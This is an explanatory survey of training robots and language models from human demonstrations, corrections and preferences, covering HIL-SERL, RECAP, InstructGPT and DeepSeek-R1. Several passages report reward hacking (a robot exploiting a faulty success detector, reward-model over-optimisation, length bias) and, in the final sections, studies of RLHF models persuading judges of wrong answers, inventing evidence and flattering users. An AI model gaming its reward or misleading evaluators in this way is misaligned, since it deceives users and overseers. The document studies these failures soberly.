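Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot driving around obstacles and asked raters to attach tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path" to their choices. Their reward model predicts both the reward and the tags from the same internal layer. To predict "safe clearance", the model has to represent the distance to obstacles in this layer, and the reward output can then use that information.

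The robot learned from the task's own reward plus a small share of the model's, weighted at 0.1 or 0.2. Nayak and colleagues also tried a penalty that kept the predicted reward small and smooth over time, which requires nothing further from the rater. They measured how often the robot reached its goal without a collision, and how often three judges preferred its route without knowing which method had produced it:

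| How the reward model learned | Success (weight 0.1 / 0.2) | Preferred by judges (weight 0.1 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% / 65.0% | 33.1% / 23.1% |
| With reasons | 73.3% / 68.3% | 65.4% / 66.6% |
| With the smoothness penalty | 75.0% / 81.7% | 68.3% / 81.8% |
| With both | 78.3% / 73.3% | 67.2% / 80.0% |

Comparisons with reasons clearly did better than comparisons alone, especially in the judges' opinion. But the smoothness penalty alone did at least as well on both measures, and adding reasons to it raised the success rate at one weight and lowered it at the other. The 350 comparisons on one simple task are not enough to tell whether reasons are worth collecting when a penalty that takes none of the rater's time is available.

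## Demonstrations, corrections and success labels on real robots

Hopper practised its backflip for about 70 hours in simulation, but a physical robot has to practise in real time. An arm that chooses ten actions per second would need 58 days without a break to take the 50 million steps of one Atari run. After each attempt, a person or a scripted motion has to put the parts back, and a failed attempt can break them. Physical tasks such as sliding a memory card into its slot also produce no score, so the robot's designers need some other way to recognise success.

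In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to train robot arms on three tasks by trial and error alone, and the success rate was 0% on all three. With human help, the same algorithm reached 100% on each task within two hours.

### Taking over from the robot

Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from the policy's own mistakes. DAgger supplies the missing examples by having an expert choose the right action in the states that the policy reaches. A 20-second robot task at ten actions per second has 200 steps. At one mistake per thousand steps, behavioural cloning has a worst-case loss of 40. Suppose the expert can recover from any single mistake with at most 5 added to the loss, and the policy errs just as rarely in the states it reaches by itself. DAgger's bound is then 5 × 0.001 × 200 = 1. Doubling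 the length of the task quadruples the bound for behavioural cloning to 160, but only doubles DAgger's to 2.

The original DAgger is awkward to use with a robot arm because the expert would have to look at a camera image and specify exactly how the gripper should move next, without being able to move it. In a later version, HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the expert watches the robot and takes over briefly when it is doing badly. The program adds these corrections to the dataset and retrains the policy to imitate them. The trainer who taught a TurtleBot with COACH could only approve or disapprove, but a correction also shows the robot what to do.

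A correction is also an evaluation, since the operator wouldn't have taken over if the robot had been doing fine. HG-DAgger doesn't use this evaluation.

### How HIL-SERL trains an arm

Luo and colleagues' system, HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning), uses success labels, demonstrations and corrections together. Training a new task goes as follows:

1. The operator steers the arm through the task and collects about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else, which takes around five minutes. A network learns from these examples to detect success in camera images. Its verdict becomes the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and otherwise 0.
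2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches, holding a SpaceMouse, a controller for movement in three dimensions. The operator takes over when the robot is stuck or about to do something it can't recover from.
4. Meanwhile, a separate program keeps training the policy on all this data and regularly sends the robot an updated version.

The success detector is usually more than 95% accurate, but its errors leave room for reward hacking. If the detector mistook a card lying on top of the slot for an inserted one, the robot could learn to leave it there, just as the simulated gripper learned to only appear to grasp an object. When Luo and colleagues find such errors, they add more examples and retrain the detector.

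The program keeps two memories. One holds the demonstrations and corrections, and the other holds everything from practice, including the corrections. Each training batch takes half its moves from each memory. Suppose the demonstrations contain 2,500 moves and an hour of practice contains 36,000. Ignoring corrections, the program draws each demonstrated move about 14 times as often as each practice move. The few minutes of human demonstration therefore continue to influence training as the practice data grows.

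The learning algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions the current policy wouldn't have chosen. As in Q-learning, a network estimates the value of an action, whether the robot or the operator chose it. Because an arm can move in infinitely many ways, the program can't compare the values of all possible movements, as Q-learning would. A second network therefore learns to output movements to which the first assigns high values. The gripper can only open, close or stay as it is, so the program can choose the option with the highest value.

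HG-DAgger trains the robot to copy a correction, whereas HIL-SERL uses the correction as evidence about which actions work. A robot trained with HIL-SERL can therefore become faster than its operator. With ten actions per second and a discount factor of 0.99, a success after 8.3 seconds is worth 0.99⁸³ = 0.43 at the start of the attempt, and one after 4.8 seconds is worth 0.62. Unlike imitating the operator, maximising this value favours faster movements.

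Too much help from the operator can inflate the value estimates. If the robot keeps jamming the card at an angle and the operator takes over each time to complete the insertion, the reward passes back through the Q-values to the jammed position. That position then gets a higher value, even though the robot can't get out of it alone. Luo and colleagues warn that long rescues like this can make training unstable, especially early on. They found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

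### Near-perfect results at Berkeley

Luo and colleagues, who work at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the trained policies without an operator, for 100 attempts per task. The table shows eight of the twelve individual tasks:

| Task | Training | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time, imitation | Time, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
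| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel (two arms) | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Hand over an object (two arms) | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | – | – |
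| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

Imitation's success rate averaged 49.7% across the twelve tasks, while HIL-SERL never failed. A policy that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row, so the result for a single task doesn't prove that the policy never fails. With HIL-SERL, the robot also assembled a whole IKEA shelf in all ten attempts, compared with one in ten for imitation. For the shelf, the robot ran three trained policies one after another, with scripted movements in between and up to two tries at each part.

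In most tasks, "imitation" means HG-DAgger with the same number of attempts and roughly as many corrections, so HIL-SERL's advantage did not come from more human data. A person can't usefully correct a whip in mid-swing or an object in the air, so for those two tasks Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with behavioural cloning, trained on 50 demonstrations of the whip and 200 of the flip.

They also tried reinforcement learning with 200 demonstrations and no corrections, which succeeded in 100% of attempts at the flip, 48% at the memory card and none at the dashboard. Corrections were therefore necessary for the dashboard, where two arms have to lift a panel and line up several pins at once, but not for the flip.

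Luo and colleagues attribute the difference from imitation to the robot's own exploration. When they plotted the gripper's positions during memory card training, the positions gradually formed a funnel leading to the slot, while under HG-DAgger they stayed more spread out. In informal tests, the robot also recovered when someone deliberately interfered, for instance by moving the motherboard during an insertion or forcing the gripper open. But each task required training from scratch, and Luo and colleagues did not test the policies outside the laboratory's fixed setups.

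### An outside test with the opposite result

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, ran HIL-SERL's public code on a different arm at Tsinghua University. (The two first authors named Luo are different people.) They compared it with HG-DAgger and with their own method, ReF-HIL, giving each the same 20 demonstrations. The figures come from 60 attempts per task without an operator:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ReF-HIL |
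|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into position | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Fit a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95% |
| Pick up and insert a plug | 5% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Route a two-branched cable | 5% | 0% | 95% |

Here imitation beat HIL-SERL on every task. Training time may be part of the reason, because HIL-SERL needed one to six hours at Berkeley, while the Tsinghua comparison was about learning quickly and ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes. Luo, Wang and colleagues also had to adapt the code to their robot, and researchers usually know best how to tune their own method. The result is good evidence that HIL-SERL's performance doesn't automatically carry over to another laboratory, but much weaker evidence that the method is worse than imitation. ReF-HIL's success rates still come only from its developers.

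Luo, Wang and colleagues argue that HIL-SERL wastes part of what the operator tells it, because it stores corrections as data but ignores the disapproval behind them. ReF-HIL uses this disapproval to change the values of up to ten robot actions just before each takeover. It compares each action with a reference action, which comes from a second policy trained on successful human attempts. If c is a small margin and ΔA is the value of the robot's action minus that of the reference action, the loss is

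max(0, c + ΔA)

averaged over the recorded actions. Suppose c is 0.05 and the network rates the robot's action 0.02 above the reference. The loss is 0.07, and it reaches zero only when the robot's action has fallen to 0.05 below the reference. This counteracts the mistake in the example of the jammed card, where the operator's rescue made the jam look valuable. The operator can also mark a position as beyond recovery, and the program then gives it the value of a failed attempt.

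ReF-HIL also sets a lower limit on its value estimates so that the network does not underestimate the value of successful operators' actions. A "fence" confines the search for better actions to those close to what people did, but within it the robot can depart from the human example without penalty. When the researchers added such a penalty for cable routing, success after about 70 minutes was 45%, compared with 90% without it, based on one training run of each kind. Success in cable routing fell from 95% to 46.7% when they removed both the lower limit and the loss for actions before a takeover. Removing the fence raised success on the gear task from 95% to 100%.

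### RECAP: learning from good and bad attempts

HIL-SERL and ReF-HIL each train a small policy for one short task. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied the same three kinds of human help to a large model that had already learned many tasks. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. The researchers first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. They then used a method called RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies) to improve it at particular jobs, including folding laundry and making espresso.

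The model first learns each job from demonstrations. The robot then attempts the job several hundred times. An expert watches some of the attempts and takes over when necessary, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. This label alone is a very sparse reward. A robot that issues 50 commands per second sends 30,000 of them in a ten-minute attempt to fold and label a cardboard box, and the success or failure label doesn't show which commands were good.

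RECAP fills this gap with a value function, a second network that predicts how far the robot is from success. The reward is −1 for each step, 0 for success and a large negative number for failure, so in a successful attempt the value of a state is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of the robot's next actions is the reward over those steps, plus the value at the end of them, minus the value at the start.

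Suppose the network expects a shirt to take another 100 steps. Fifty steps later, it expects only 30 more. The advantage is

−50 − 30 + 100 = +20

because the robot has saved 20 steps. If it had dropped a sleeve and now needed 90 more, the advantage would be −50 − 90 + 100 = −40. The value function can thus pick out a clumsy moment in a successful attempt, or a good one in an attempt that later failed.

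RECAP then trains the policy to imitate everything in the dataset, but with an extra line of text in the input. The line is "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns both kinds of action, and when the robot works on its own, the input always contains the positive line. Plain behavioural cloning, which has no such line, would also copy mistakes such as the dropped sleeve. RECAP always labels corrections positive, which assumes that the expert's actions are good.

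After each round, the company retrains both networks on all the data collected for the task. It starts from the original pretrained versions each time because repeatedly training the latest version could make the model drift.

### What RECAP gained, according to its developers

Amin and colleagues measured throughput, the number of tasks the robot completed successfully per hour. Compared with a model that had learned each task from demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled throughput for making espresso and for varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which they tested with button-up shirts.

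The gains didn't always need corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds with no one taking over, and throughput rose by 50%. In another test, the shirt started in a position that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, raised success to 97%. Box assembly was slower to improve. Each round had 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with an expert ready to take over. Throughput fell after the first round, but after the second it was twice the starting level.

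Amin and colleagues also gave the same laundry data to two established reinforcement learning methods, and neither improved much on the model trained from demonstrations. RECAP's result therefore depended on how it used the attempts as well as on having them. It is less clear how much the corrections contributed, because the laundry runs had none and the box runs combined them with hundreds of unaided attempts.

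All of these figures come from Physical Intelligence's own tests. The company also reports that its robots made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. These runs show that the robots can keep working for hours, but they don't replace an independent measurement of how often the robots fail.

*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes three other systems that combine these elements differently. ConRFT mixes behavioural cloning with Q-learning, HAPO uses takeovers to steer a VLA away from bad movements, and RaC learns from corrections how to recover during long tasks. The paper criticises such systems for using reinforcement learning for the entire task, when dividing the task into stages could leave less to learn.

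### The person holding the controller

Luo, Xu and colleagues measured the share of each attempt that the operator controlled, averaged over 20 attempts. Under HIL-SERL, this share fell to zero by the end of training as the robot improved. Early corrections were long, and later ones only had to fix small errors. Under HG-DAgger, the share didn't fall consistently, so the operator kept working without making the robot much better.

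The share of interventions can fall without the robot improving, because the operator decides when to take over and may do so less often when tired or more trusting of the robot. Success rates during training can overstate the robot's ability, because the operator may rescue attempts that would otherwise fail. The separate tests without an operator are therefore much better evidence of progress.

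The operator must also keep watching when there is nothing to correct, for 1 to 2.5 hours in most of the Berkeley tasks and 6 hours for the timing belt. None of these experiments was designed to compare fresh operators with tired ones, or experts with beginners. The Berkeley researchers ran the training themselves and Physical Intelligence employed expert operators, so neither result shows what would happen if a factory worker with an hour's instruction used the controller.

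Even experts give inconsistent demonstrations. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that averages them will drive straight into it. Luo, Xu and colleagues tested whether this inconsistency explained why imitation did so badly by training a diffusion policy, a type of network that can represent several ways of doing the same thing, on 200 demonstrations per task. It inserted the memory card in only 27% of attempts, about as often as HG-DAgger, so conflicting demonstrations were probably not the main difficulty there. The researchers think the task depends more on constant small adjustments as the card approaches the slot.

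Amin and colleagues point out that a takeover also disrupts the robot's movement, and that experts can't guarantee their corrections will be equally good. An operator can take over to show a robot how to pick up a dropped cup, but can hardly teach it this way to make the whole drink slightly faster. In RECAP, corrections mainly address large mistakes, and the robot improves the rest of its behavior through its own attempts.

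### Judging robots by more than one standard

A success label leaves out most of what people care about in a robot's work. For example, an attempt can still be labeled a success if the robot drops a plate into the right place. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to compare recordings of a real robot arm. The annotators watched two attempts side by side, as in the backflip experiment, but judged qualities such as speed and smoothness separately.

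It can be hard to choose which of two attempts is better overall. In one task, the robot had to move toast from a tray to a plate. It might use its gripper's fingers instead of the spatula in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another. Annotators could write their own criteria for this task, and they made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of recordings, under 41 labels. For the other tasks, the researchers fixed the criteria in advance.

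The reward model is a language model that can process images. It receives a question, such as "What is the score for speed?", and images from the whole attempt. It learns from the annotators' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to each criterion separately. After rescaling, a score of 0 is average and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above average.

The next step resembles RECAP. The policy learns to reproduce each recorded attempt from an instruction that includes its scores, for example "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: −2.1" for a fairly quick attempt with very poor hygiene. The researchers then ask the policy for high scores. The robot makes new attempts, the annotators compare them, and training continues.

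Torne and colleagues tested each method 20 times per task. One alternative learned from a single overall judgement per pair, and another imitated the demonstrations together with the robot's successful attempts:

| Task | Pairs compared | Separate criteria | Overall judgement | Imitation with successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 325 | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Put toast on a plate | 295 | 70% | 10% | 30% |
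| Fold shorts | 239 | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the chosen bowl | 250 | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The number of pairs refers to the method with separate criteria. The researchers collected extra pairs for the overall judgement until it had about as many labels, so the number of labels alone doesn't explain the advantage of separate criteria. For the shorts, the overall judgement had fewer labels but took more of the annotators' time. The cube task is a less fair comparison, because each bowl was one of the separate criteria and only that method could be steered towards a particular bowl. Without that task, separate criteria still average 73%, compared with 39% for overall judgements and 40% for imitation.

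Collecting each label was also about 1.85 times as fast with separate criteria, because the annotator watched a pair once and answered several questions about it. At that rate, a pair with five answers, as in the toast task, would still take about 2.7 times as long as a pair with one.

These results come from the method's developers, three of whom ran the robot experiments and collected the preferences. With 20 attempts per task, most of the percentages are also uncertain by about ten points. The difference in the toast task is large enough to be convincing despite this, but the experiment provides little evidence of how well the method would work with annotators from outside the laboratory.

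Torne and colleagues also tested a version of RECAP's advantage labels in simulation. A robot had to put two objects in the right boxes in the right order, without dropping them. It succeeded in 17% of attempts with advantage labels and 84% with separate criteria. Torne and co-author Chelsea Finn had both worked on RECAP, so this wasn't an independent test. The simulated robot also used a small network trained from scratch, whereas RECAP was designed for a large pretrained model. Still, the result suggests that a value function has little to learn from when almost every attempt fails, because almost all the attempts then get the same success label.

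As the robot improved, the annotators became more demanding. In the early rounds of folding shorts, they mostly judged whether the robot had made each fold. Once it could fold reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and the final alignment. The people who rated MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog had also judged it against its earlier behaviour. With separate criteria, the reward model can learn the new standard for wrinkles without changing its scores for whether the robot made the fold.

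## Language models trained on written examples and ranked answers

People can train a chatbot with demonstrations and evaluations, as they do a robot arm. They write good answers for it to imitate, and they judge the answers it produces. The program behind a chatbot is a language model, a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next.

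### Writing as a series of actions

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy and each token it generates is an action. The state is the user's prompt plus the model's reply so far. An episode is one complete answer, which ends when the model outputs an end-of-text token.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models this way to summarise Reddit posts. Their reward model scored only finished summaries, and the discount factor was 1, so a good summary earned the same reward with 40 tokens as with 30. An agent that chose tokens at random would almost never earn such a sparse reward.

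Before a language model learns from written examples and ranked answers, it has already trained on a vast collection of text by predicting each token from the ones before it, so it doesn't start with random behaviour. This earlier training is behavioural cloning, and everyone who wrote the text is an unwitting demonstrator. But continuing a web page is a different task from following an instruction. If a web page contains a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, the text that follows might be five ideas or another reader's question.

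### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out to make GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, follow instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, whom they chose with a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. Training had three steps:

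1. The contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 training prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the models' answers from best to worst. A reward model learned to predict their choices.
3. The model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 that had no human labels. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method, adjusted the model to raise the reward model's score.

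The result was InstructGPT. This way of training is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Ranking several answers yields more comparisons per answer read than judging two at a time. A contractor who ranks four answers produces six pairs, and one who ranks nine produces 36, so 33,000 prompts yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. These pairs overlap a great deal, since someone who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together. The reward model used the Bradley–Terry formula from the video clip experiments, but with one score for the whole answer.

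Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the given text, InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

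About 73% of the time, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the model from step 1, which had learned from written answers but not from rankings. But the rankings took extra human work, so this doesn't prove that they were a better use of the contractors' time than more demonstrations would have been. Stiennon and colleagues had the same gap in their evidence because they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations for comparison.

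The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. If every comparison had a right answer and the contractors made independent mistakes, this would mean that each of them was right about 84% of the time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had learned from, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors.

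Contractors who had produced none of the training data agreed with each other on 77.3% of comparisons and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. This is good evidence that the model had learned more than the quirks of the original 40 contractors. However, the new group came from the same agencies, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the model as fitted to the preferences of particular people, mostly their contractors and themselves. The contractors' first priority also changed, from helpfulness to the user when labelling the training data to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

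### The penalty for drifting

The reward model in step 3 is reliable only for answers similar to the ones that the contractors ranked. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the model that step 1 produced:

objective = E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

Here x is a prompt, π is the model in training, y is its answer, r is the reward model's score and π₀ is the model from step 1. E stands for an average. The second average is taken over passages z from GPT-3's original training text.

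The logarithm is zero when the trained model and the starting model give an answer the same probability. Its average over the trained model's answers is the KL divergence. A penalty on KL divergence also kept the Minecraft agent in *Video PreTraining* close to its cloned policy. Small changes in token probability add up over a long answer. If the trained model makes each of 40 tokens 10% more probable than the starting model did, the logarithm is 40 × log 1.1, or about 3.8. With β at 0.1, the penalty lowers the answer's reward by 0.38.

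Without the γ term, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The term adds training on ordinary text, which greatly reduced these declines and made little difference to the contractors' preferences.

To test what happens when the penalty is too weak, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against one fixed, early version of their reward model, using different values of β. People then compared the results with the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the reward model predicted ever greater approval while people's actual approval fell, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. In the Atari experiments, fresh labels corrected this problem, whereas the drift penalty is meant to keep the policy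 from exploiting the reward model's errors in the first place.

Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger reward model was biased towards longer summaries. They asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, the model scored the new version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training a policy to maximise such a reward encourages padding. Even after a correction for length, people preferred the best model's summaries to the Reddit users' own about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than before.

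The summary project had 64,832 comparisons, all of one kind of text. Its raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. In earlier work of this kind, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers considered poor, so Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a chat room and sent regular feedback. The high agreement is therefore partly a result of this guidance. It shows that the raters applied the researchers' standard consistently, which is useful for training a model, but it is not independent evidence that the standard is right.

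### What examples and rankings contribute

Imitation penalises every departure from the demonstrator equally. A summary that names the wrong person and one that replaces a word with its synonym can receive the same loss, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, and the model also learns to imitate the poor summaries in its data. Raters can mark down the wrong name and ignore the synonym. Their models' summaries beat the human-written ones in the training data, much as the bowling agents outplayed their trainers. (The human authors were ordinary Reddit users, so this is a lower bar than beating a skilled editor.)

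But the rankings can only work on answers that the model gives. For a single prompt, and without the γ term, the policy that maximises the objective is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers and β is 0.5:

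| Answer | Reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 53.6% |
| B | 1 | 9.99% | 44.0% |
| C | 3 | 0.01% | 2.4% |

C is by far the best answer, and its probability has risen 240-fold, but the model still rarely gives it. An answer with a starting probability of zero would stay at zero. Real training is less effective than the formula, because the model has to produce C before the reward model can score it, and that happens once in 10,000 tries. Training the model on a human demonstration of C raises its probability directly.

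So demonstrations should matter most for getting the model to give the right kind of answer, and rankings for choosing among answers of that kind. InstructGPT used both on every kind of prompt, so it is a poor test of this idea, and a better test would leave out the demonstrations.

### Checked answers instead of demonstrations

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a language model that had trained only on ordinary text, without using written answers or rankings. The questions came from fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. A correct final number earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. For programming tasks, a program ran the model's code on test cases. The model earned a further reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in marked sections. The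 researchers called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), gave every answer an advantage by comparing it with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58, and training makes the correct ones more probable. If all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

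On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It didn't get stuck as the Atari agents did in Montezuma's Revenge because it could already solve some problems at the start. On a problem that the model solves 15.6% of the time, at least one of 16 attempts succeeds in 93% of cases. Guo and colleagues attribute this head start to the original training text, which contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some answers by OpenAI's models that people had posted online. R1-Zero therefore still relied on human examples, although it learned without demonstrations made for the purpose.

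This mostly fits the idea that reinforcement learning chooses among answers the model can already produce. But an answer from R1-Zero can run to thousands of tokens, and the original model might have been able to write any sentence of it but had practically no chance of writing the whole answer. Over training, the answers grew much longer, and words associated with checking one's work, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as frequent.

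Guo and colleagues also loosened the drift penalty by replacing the reference model π₀ with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. In the table above, one such replacement followed by a second round of training would raise answer C from 2.4% to 72%. With a learned reward model, letting the policy move that far would risk the collapse that Stiennon and colleagues saw, but a check against a known answer is much harder to exploit.

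### What the demonstrations restored

R1-Zero solved problems well, but its output was unpleasant to read, and it switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning. It also did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. Guo and colleagues built the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, by going back to the original model and starting with a few thousand demonstrations. To make these, they kept R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural conversational style, another language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

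Training then alternated between the two methods. After the few thousand examples came reinforcement learning on checkable questions, then imitation of about 800,000 examples (mostly correct solutions that the model itself had generated), and finally reinforcement learning with both checked answers and reward models. These are the scores at each stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | First examples | Checked answers | 800,000 examples | Final R1 |
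|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended questions (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Open-ended questions (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |

Training on a few thousand examples improved instruction following more than R1-Zero's entire training did, and reinforcement learning on checkable questions then barely raised that score. This strongly supports the view that demonstrations set the form of an answer. The demonstrations also passed on a good part of R1-Zero's reasoning skill, since the original model solved 15.6% of the AIME problems before imitating the first examples and 59% afterward.

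People prefer reasoning they can follow, but making the model's reasoning more readable reduced performance on some tasks. R1 never regained R1-Zero's score on the Chinese olympiad. To stop the model from mixing languages, Guo and colleagues also added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this slightly reduced coding performance.

### When raters cannot check the answer

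DeepSeek's checks need a known answer or a set of tests. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct, and they saw no dependable way to reward writing automatically. Such tasks need a judge, but a judge who cannot tell whether an answer is correct can only reward it for seeming correct, so training will produce answers that seem correct whether or not they are.

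Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew the correct answers, but the people judging the model did not.

Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers about the passages, with three minutes per question. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Ten students with experience in the programming language judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had written them before or after reinforcement learning. They were paid more for correct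 judgements.

Training used three different rewards. For the passages, one reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had tended to try only a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
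|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin. Wen and colleagues found that the trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The wrong programs were harder to read, and in the examples the researchers examined, they passed every test the students thought of.

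There are serious doubts about what caused these numbers. In December 2025, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reported major bugs in the code. In the passage task, the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it had no way to reward correct answers. The program also cut the passages so short that in about 87% of cases the model being trained could not have worked out the answer either. When the three researchers fixed the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim.

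The critics object that the original experiment did not show models learning to mislead people under normal conditions, though they don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to do so. They are right about the passage task, because a developer would not normally hide the text from both the model and its judge. The experiment illustrates the extreme case, in which neither can check anything and the model can only learn to be persuasive.

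*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence. It compared a model before and after RLHF on several kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that are true but create a false impression. After training, over 80% of the answers received the highest satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% from the baseline. In a benchmark called Marketplace, all four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent. (Flattery is a related problem, of which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o.)

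### Written rules and model judges

Human judgement is expensive; the summaries alone took thousands of hours of raters' time. One alternative is to write down the standard and have another language model apply it. By January 2025, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek had done this for helpfulness. They had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers to users' questions, and used the comparisons to train the reward model for R1's final stage.

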